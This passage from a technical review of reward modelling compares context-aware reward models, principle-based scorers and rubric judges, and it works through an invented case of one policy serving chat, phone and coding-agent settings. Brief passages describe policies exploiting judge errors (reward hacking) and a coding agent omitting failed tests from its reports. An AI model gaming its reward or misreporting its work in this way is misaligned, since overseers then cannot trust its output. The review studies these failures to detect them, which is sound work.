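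Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with PPO, using reward models trained on HH-RLHF for dialogue and on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts for summarization. GPT-4o compared the responses on 100 prompts per task. The table gives wins, ties and losses for the policy trained with AttnRM.

| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a standard reward model | 36–44–20 | 38–40–22 | 62–9–29 |
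| Policy trained with DPO | 54–29–17 | 45–29–26 | 81–13–6 |
| Policy trained with WARM, an average of several reward models | 29–53–18 | 24–58–18 | 47–11–42 |

The advantage over the standard reward model is probably real on all three tasks, and largest for summaries, which a scorer cannot judge without the original post. The differences from WARM are small enough to be due to chance. On four sets of comparisons unlike the training data, average accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%.

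A reward model that attends more to the context does not necessarily use it better. It could attend closely to "do not use lists" and still favour a response with a list, because it was never trained on a comparison in which using a list made a response worse. AttnRM changes which parts of the input the model draws on, but the labels still come from ordinary conversations.

The evidence on this point is thin. In one example, Dou and colleagues changed a prompt from asking for tips on a plant-based diet to asking for ways to reduce environmental impact, but kept the same response about meal planning. The standard model's score fell only from 3.06 to 2.91, while AttnRM's fell from 2.89 to 1.57. The larger drop is encouraging, but scores for one response to two different prompts are not directly comparable.

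RPR would have been a proper test. Dou and colleagues found that their standard reward model correctly changed its preference in only 19% of RPR pairs when the scenario changed, but they give no such figure for AttnRM. They also warn that too large a β makes the reward model neglect the response and produces a worse policy than the standard model does. AttnRM won more often than it lost at every value they plotted, up to β = 2, so the harm presumably begins above that.

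An operator could combine the two approaches by adding the attention terms when training on reversal pairs. Whoever marks the relevant segments would then have to mark the segment containing the operator's rule, even if the rule is only one line and the rest is unrelated.

### A separate input for the system prompt

A reward model normally receives the system prompt as the first part of one long text. *SyRuP* keeps it separate. A frozen language model turns the system prompt into internal states, one for each token. A small trainable module, the reward head, then scores the response using cross-attention, in which queries from the conversation so far retrieve information from those states.

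The head scores each possible next token, and a response's reward is the average score of its tokens. The head is trained with a Bradley-Terry objective on about 65,000 comparisons from the Multifaceted data. It adds only 4% to generation time because the system prompt's states can stay in memory while the response is generated.

The head steers generation directly, without training the policy. At each step, the system takes the language model's ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

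L + 0.05 × r + 2 × (L − L₀).

L is the language model's score for the token, r is the reward head's score, and L₀ is the language model's score when a neutral prompt replaces the operator's. The last term, the *contrastive signal*, raises the scores of tokens that the system prompt makes more likely. It doesn't need a reward model, but it does need a second run of the language model, which brings total generation time to 2.18 times normal.

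A judge, GPT-4o mini, rated the responses of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No steering | 3.25 |
| Reward head alone | 3.43 |
| Contrastive signal alone | 3.68 |
| Both | 3.95 |
| Best of four samples, chosen by an ordinary reward model | 3.60 |
| GenARM, a competing method with a trained reward | 3.74 |

The contrastive signal helped more than the reward head, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The ordinary reward model in the fifth row was trained on the same comparisons and read the system prompt as part of a single text. It did better than the reward head, but it chose between finished responses while the reward head chose between tokens, so the ratings do not show which design judges better.

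About two thirds of the gain from steering seems to be general quality, at least as this judge scores it, and one third is specific to the system prompt. This estimate comes from swapping the scoring criteria. Each test question appears with several system prompts, and each prompt has its own criteria. Steering raised the average score by 0.70 points when the judge applied the criteria for the response's own prompt, and by 0.46 points (from 3.12 to 3.58) when it applied those for a different prompt.

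Results on other tests vary. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns, the share of fully correct responses rose from 6.5% to 25.0%, compared with 9.6% for GenARM. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can verify, the differences from competing steering methods were not statistically significant. On RealGuardrails, the pass rate rose from 16.7% to only 23.0%.

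The reward head also gives worse results when it is weighted more heavily. On a development set, raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the average rating from 3.91 to 2.24. Training a policy on the head's scores would optimize for them much more strongly than choosing among ten likely tokens does, so a team should not assume that the head could serve as a training reward.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

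ArmoRM, one of the older scorers in the formatting tests, adapts to the prompt in another way. It rates a response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a small network reads the prompt and sets the weight of each:

score = w₁(prompt) × rating₁ + w₂(prompt) × rating₂ + …

If the prompt includes the deployment context, the weights can change with that context. Thonet and colleagues' speech scorer has the same form, but its weight for each feature is fixed.

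If attribute weights cannot be negative, changing them can reverse only some rankings. A response rated higher than another on every attribute scores higher whatever the weights are. A formatted answer can therefore lose to a plain one over the telephone only if some attribute, such as ease of following by ear, favours the plain one. The network that sets the weights must also be trained on comparisons in which the context affects which response is better, or it will learn the same weights for a caller as for a reader.

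### Showing the preference by example

Sometimes an operator can recognise the right response more easily than describe it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model that receives example comparisons in its input, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The model infers the preference behind the examples and uses it to score a new response, with no change to its parameters.

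During training, the input includes between 1 and 16 examples. The model produces a utility u and a confidence s for each response. The predicted probability that one response wins is σ(u₁ − u₂), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the two confidences determine how certain that prediction is. An extra loss term, a KL divergence with weight λ/N for N examples, pushes the prediction towards complete uncertainty.

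This changes the best possible prediction. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the chosen response's lead grows, so it never stops pushing the scores apart. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss has a finite optimum, at which the odds in favour of the chosen response are

1 + N/λ.

With λ = 0.1, these odds are 11 to 1 after one example and 161 to 1 after sixteen, which correspond to score gaps of 2.4 and 5.1, so more examples allow more confident scores. In an ablation with 32 examples, the average error in matching a mixture of preferences was 0.26 for plain Bradley-Terry training with examples in the input and 0.10 for the full method. Removing the KL term from the full method raised the error to 0.25, so that term accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

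The strongest evidence of steering comes from reversed labels. Hong and colleagues gave the model examples in which the more harmful or less honest response was labelled as preferred, and it followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of new pairs. A fixed reward model cannot do this. The examples can also specify a compromise, because as the share favouring helpful answers over refusals rose, the model's preference shifted gradually from refusals towards answers.

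With enough examples, the method roughly matches existing models on ordinary preferences. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A static Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% without examples, and ArmoRM scored 67.7%. The examples came from the same part of the benchmark as the test pairs, and an operator may not be able to supply examples that match as closely.

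Using many examples also makes the input long. If each example has two 300-token responses, 64 examples add 38,400 tokens, not counting the prompts. A written summary is shorter, and Pitis and colleagues show that it can preserve most of the information. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each simulated user from 32 of their choices. With this profile, CARM matched 76.2% of the user's other choices on average, compared with 80.3% with the true profile and 52.8% with none.

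Hong and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. It solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500 when the reward model's input included eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, compared with 51.4% when a conventional reward model supplied the reward and 50.4% when a program checked the answers. On 500 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance. The reward was a transformed confidence multiplied by u, a formula Hong and colleagues call a heuristic. Training constrains only differences in u, so its zero point is arbitrary, and moving that point could change which response gets the larger reward.

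They did not test preferences about speech, agents' messages or operators' rules. An operator who tries the method in these settings should choose the examples carefully. If the better answer for callers is also the shorter one in all eight examples, the model may infer a preference for short answers and penalise a second sentence that the caller needs. Including some pairs in which the longer spoken answer is better would remove that ambiguity, and a reversal test with other examples would show whether the model had inferred the right preference.

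## Stating the criteria at scoring time, and choosing among the remedies

A team that adds a phone assistant to a chat product may have no preference reversal pairs for speech and no time to collect them. It can instead write a description of a good spoken answer and include it in the scorer's input with each response. The team can then change the standard just by editing the description, provided the scorer can apply standards it wasn't trained on.

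### Scorers that take the standard as text

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that receives a prompt, a list of responses and a *principle*, which is a short statement of what to reward, such as clear language without jargon. The scorer writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the whole list. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, style, tone and logic, and kept 50 for testing.

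To produce the training labels, four large judge models scored every response in about 4,000 combinations of a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. For each combination, an algorithm kept the longest ranking that most of the judges supported. Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model writes several evaluations of the same list and gets a higher reward for those closer to the judges' ranking. Reversing two responses that are far apart in quality reduces the reward the most.

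The accompanying benchmark, RABench, applies the 50 held-out principles to prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle, the same four judges ranked them, and two people checked every ranking. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 (82.5%), while three fixed reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

RABench is a fairly weak test of whether a scorer uses the principle. All the answers to a prompt are written to follow the same principle, so the more capable model's answer tends to win whatever the principle is. A version of RewardAnything given no principle in training or testing still scored 67.4%. On reversal pairs it would have scored about 50%. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four judges that produced the labels, and RewardAnything learned from all four, so both had an advantage over the fixed models.

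Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from human feedback. They started with a public dataset in which annotators explain in a few sentences what they liked or disliked about a response. A language model turned these comments into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the code is readable, and quoted the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators had made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The scorer receives a prompt, one response and one principle, and its score is

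log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, the score is 2.2. One version answers immediately with a single token, and another writes out its reasoning first.

Their benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one response satisfies a principle and the other does not. The principles concern qualities such as accuracy, clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. The table also includes RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in each Hard comparison has the richer style.

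| Scorer | Source of its standard | Time per task | PrincipleBench (%) | RM-Bench Easy (%) | RM-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, one token | Written principle | Under 0.1 s | 91.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| RLBFF, with reasoning | Written principle | Over 10 s | 83.8 | 88.9 | 83.4 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Written principle | Over 10 s | 73.5 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Bradley-Terry model, similar data | Comparisons | Under 0.1 s | 89.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
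| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Comparisons | Under 0.1 s | 89.7 | 92.1 | 63.5 |

A written principle makes little difference on PrincipleBench. The Bradley-Terry model scored 2.1 points below the best scorer, which is within sampling error. Almost everyone wants a correct answer that does not repeat itself, so general preferences usually favor the same response as the principle.

The evidence from RM-Bench is stronger. The one-token scorer was 16.3 points better than the Bradley-Terry model on Hard comparisons and only 3.7 points worse on Easy ones, a better tradeoff than FsfairX got from the length penalty. It still scored 79.6% on Hard when it used a single principle, "accuracy of information", for every part of the benchmark.

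RewardAnything scored low on PrincipleBench partly because a stricter rule required it to choose the right response in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. A scorer that rates one response at a time cannot have this order bias.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from text to images, video and sound. Its scorers receive a criterion as a system message, followed by a prompt and the responses. The training data combine 248,000 general comparisons with 69,000 that each include a criterion that GPT-4o wrote to favour one response or the other. For the benchmark's 3,725 pairs, people wrote the criteria and chose the better response. With ties excluded, the scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss got 85.8% of the text pairs right, compared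 with 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When the test included ties, accuracy on text was 75.3%. Training on the general comparisons alone gave 54.9%, lower than the model's 61.4% before any reward training. This fits with CARM's gains from reversal pairs. Omni-Reward is also less relevant to voice products than its name suggests, because neither of its audio tasks involves a spoken reply. One is answering questions in text about ten-second clips, and the other is generating sounds from a description.

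Two of these projects also trained policies. Yu and colleagues used one principle about how to refuse, with 2,000 prompts and no preference data. When refusing harmful requests, their policy offered an alternative more often than one trained with a Skywork reward model. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. Their policy never saw the principles, which works for qualities that every user wants. A policy that has to behave differently on the phone needs the deployment setting in its prompt, or it can only learn a compromise between settings.

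### Rubrics that change with the task

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge checks. Several systems from 2026 write a new rubric for each kind of task. In *AdaRubric* (2026), a language model reads a description of an agent's task and writes about five weighted criteria with examples of each score level. The system reuses the rubric for every trajectory of that type, which reduces the cost of model calls by more than 95%. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) first classifies the prompt, then adds instructions for that class to the request for criteria. A judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion separately.

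These rubrics depend on the task or the prompt, so the deployment context affects them only if someone includes it in one of those. In the second system, the judge reads the user's question, the response and one criterion, so a rule from the operator has to appear in the criterion itself, for example "uses no symbols, because a synthesiser will read the answer aloud".

Rubrics written by a model can also make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.04% to 50.63% when it used rubrics it had generated. For the few demands that define a product, a person should probably write the criteria. The instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) are a reasonable guide for people too: one requirement per criterion, a clear line between pass and fail, and no vague words such as "good".

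### Where written criteria go wrong

Writers often list several goals without saying which matters most. When Yu and colleagues tried different principles on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, RewardAnything got 81.6% right with a principle that put correctness first and used length only to break ties, but did notably worse with one that gave the two equal weight. A principle favoring "accurate and detailed" responses could do worse than one that simply favored good responses. The wrong answer in these comparisons is the detailed one, so a preference for detail counts in its favor, though Yu and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive.

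An operator who asks for "friendly and complete" spoken answers could have the same problem. A safer version would be: "The answer must address the caller's question. Among answers that do, prefer the one easiest to follow by ear. Never prefer an answer because it is longer."

Judges also apply each criterion less accurately when the list is long, much as they did with long profiles in EVALUESTEER. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, measured this with criteria from instruction-following benchmarks, many of them based on system prompts. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria) was 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 77.4% to 69.9%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found across six judges that the order of the criteria matters too.

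A judge may also apply standards other than the stated criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on the stated criteria could explain between 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (GPT-4o mini) of the variation in their overall verdicts. A team can avoid this problem by having the judge assess only the individual criteria and adding up the results in code.

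Brevity matters in both voice and agent work, but it is unusually hard to judge. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with people on explanations of software failures. The judges and people agreed in 74 to 88% of cases on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but in only 58% on whether it was brief enough, and the judges passed too many explanations as brief. The study had only 24 explanations, and the human raters never agreed unanimously on brevity, so the criterion was probably too vague. A criterion such as "Contains no praise for the user and no offer of further work" would be easier to apply.

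Good criteria can remove much of the preference for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges using a rubric gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question. But one model family's answers averaged about 230 characters and scored 0.875 on average, while another's averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. Longer answers to a given question apparently scored well because they met more of the criteria. The comparison covers only two model families, so better content in the shorter answers could have hidden a small preference for length.

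Training a policy on the judge's verdicts is a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a rubric and evaluated it with two judges. After training, Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, scored the policy 17.7 points higher on coverage and 8.2 points lower on physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it only 5.5 points higher on coverage and 28.1 points lower on the physicians' criteria. The share of physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to 44 to 46% after. A team should therefore evaluate the trained policy with people or with a judge from another family.

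Generative scoring also takes a lot of computation. If a run samples ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts, ranking each list takes 2,000 calls, scoring each response separately takes 20,000, and comparing every pair takes 90,000. Checking six criteria separately for each response takes 120,000 calls, which would take about 333 hours one after another at 10 seconds each, compared with 3.3 hours at 0.1 seconds. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

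### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What the team supplies | Cost per score | What a new setting needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | A pattern or test | Almost nothing | A new rule | The policy can satisfy the rule without meeting its purpose |
| Judge with written criteria | Criteria and some examples that people have checked | High if the judge reasons in words | New text | The judge may apply its own preferences |
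| Context-conditioned reward model | Reversal pairs made under real conditions | Low | More reversal pairs | A strong general preference may outweigh the context |
| Separate reward model per setting | Ordinary comparisons from each setting | Low | A new dataset and a new model | Settings and operators' rules can combine in too many ways |

**Rules in code** suit demands that a program can check, such as no markdown in speech, a word limit or valid JSON. Pan and colleagues suggest using rules to check the structure of a response's format, which the four judges they analysed in detail assessed correctly only 67 to 86% of the time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a judge for subjective qualities and programs for strict formatting.

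A rule can also depend on the setting, which solves part of a problem that uniform penalties could not. In the invented pooled-preference example, a program that is given the setting can apply the right adjustment to markdown answers in each case, a bonus of 0.15 in chat and a penalty of 3.64 on the phone. For a complete ban on markdown, the penalty should exceed any advantage the answer could gain elsewhere in its score.

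But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. One that looks for hyphens at the start of a line will miss a list made with other bullet characters, or with none, and may penalise a line that starts with a negative number. A spoken answer with no symbols passes even if it is empty or far too long. The rule therefore needs a quality score alongside it, and someone should read the answers that score highest.

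**Written criteria** work well for requirements that people can describe and apply consistently. A team can check this by having two people separately apply the criterion to 50 responses. If they often disagree, the judge has no clear standard to follow.

The judge also needs a test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose that a valid judge must change its verdict after a small edit that affects the quality being judged and keep it after one that does not. If the criterion is about padding, adding a compliment to an agent's report should turn a pass into a fail, but adding the name of a changed file should not.

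A team needs to collect **new comparisons** when people can recognise a good response only by using it. Callers may know which answer they could follow but not be able to say why, and a supervisor may not learn which of an agent's progress notes were useful until the agent has gone wrong. The team can then use the comparisons to train either one reward model conditioned on context or a separate model for each setting.

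Training a separate reward model for each context is simpler, because each model doesn't need to be told the context and so can't ignore it. The reward model that Cho and colleagues trained on spoken answers is one example. This approach makes sense for a few stable settings with plenty of data, but three settings and 20 operators make 60 combinations. A context-conditioned model can learn general quality once and apply it in all of them.

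Separate reward models may also score on different scales. If the gaps between responses' scores are twice as large in the phone model as in the others, it will change the policy's log-odds twice as much, so the team should rescale the scores until typical gaps match. GRPO already rescales scores within each group of responses, which can magnify trivial differences.

### One policy in three settings

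Suppose a company trains one policy to serve a text chat, a phone assistant and a coding agent. It starts with a chat-trained reward model that likes lists and long answers. In this invented case, the company assigns a scorer to each demand:

| Setting | Demand | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Helpful answers, with lists where readers want them | Existing reward model, after a test on the company's own prompts |
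| Phone | No markdown, web addresses or other symbols | Rule in code |
| Phone | Waits for the caller between steps | Judge with a written criterion |
| Phone | Easy to follow by ear | Reward model trained on answers that people heard |
| Coding agent | The code works | Tests |
| Coding agent | Reports only what the tool results support | Judge with a written criterion and the trajectory |
| Coding agent | No praise, restated requests or closing offers | Judge with a written criterion |
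| Coding agent | Progress notes that help a supervisor | Reward model trained on supervisors' comparisons |

The training software already has the source of each prompt, so it can choose the scorers without using a model to infer the setting. The chat reward model scores only chat responses. If it also contributed to the phone score, it would favor lists, which conflicts with the rule, and longer responses, which conflicts with the listeners' choices.

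The scores for one setting still have to be combined. For the phone, the company could use

reward = listening score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer waits between steps) − 5 × (1 if it contains symbols).

The weights are invented. With the large penalty, an answer with symbols wins only if its listening score is far higher. The small bonus lets a good answer to a simple question win without a pause. Before training, the company should score a few hundred sampled answers with this formula and have people listen to the winners.

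### Checking the trained policy

The scorers can all pass their tests and the policy can still learn the wrong lesson, for example that lists are bad everywhere. The company therefore samples 500 answers in each setting before training and again afterwards, using prompts that were not part of the run. A program counts lists and words. People, or a judge that took no part in training, mark messages that contain padding. These results are also invented:

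| Setting | Answers with a list, before → after | Median words, before → after | Messages with padding, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 60% → 34% | 230 → 150 | 45% → 30% |
| Phone | 35% → 1% | 140 → 45 | 50% → 20% |
| Coding agent | 50% → 22% | 120 → 40 | 70% → 8% |

Chat responses lost almost half their lists, and the sampling error on each share is only about 4 points. If the company looked only at the phone and the coding agent, it would miss this loss and call the run a success.

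OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of style spreading this way. It traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt set this personality. But when it tracked the rate of mentions with and without that prompt throughout training, it found that both rose by nearly the same proportion.

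Fewer lists in chat are not necessarily harmful, because some of the old lists may have been unnecessary. The company should therefore check recipes and instructions, where readers want lists, separately from questions that need one sentence. It should also test the policy with the same request in all three settings; for example, a request for a pancake recipe should still produce a list of ingredients in chat but not on the phone. Some tests should describe the phone setting in new words, in case the policy responds only to one particular sentence in the prompt.

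A phone assistant can also fail callers while using few lists and words. The trained Falcon sometimes offered tips instead of answering, and a response like that uses no lists and very few words. The company needs to measure how often callers get what they asked for, and how often the coding agent leaves out a failed test or another fact its supervisor needs.

To find out why chat answers lost their lists, the company can score the old and new answers with the chat reward model. If the new answers score lower, the change probably spread from the other settings, since the chat reward did not favour it. If they score higher, the chat reward model may prefer plainer answers. A second training run without the phone and agent rewards would test more directly whether the change came from those settings.

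If the habit did spread, the company can add more chat prompts where a list is clearly better, or stop training earlier. It should also check whether phone answers have entered the general data for later training. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI identified the cause. Even after OpenAI retired the personality, GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding agent's prompt.
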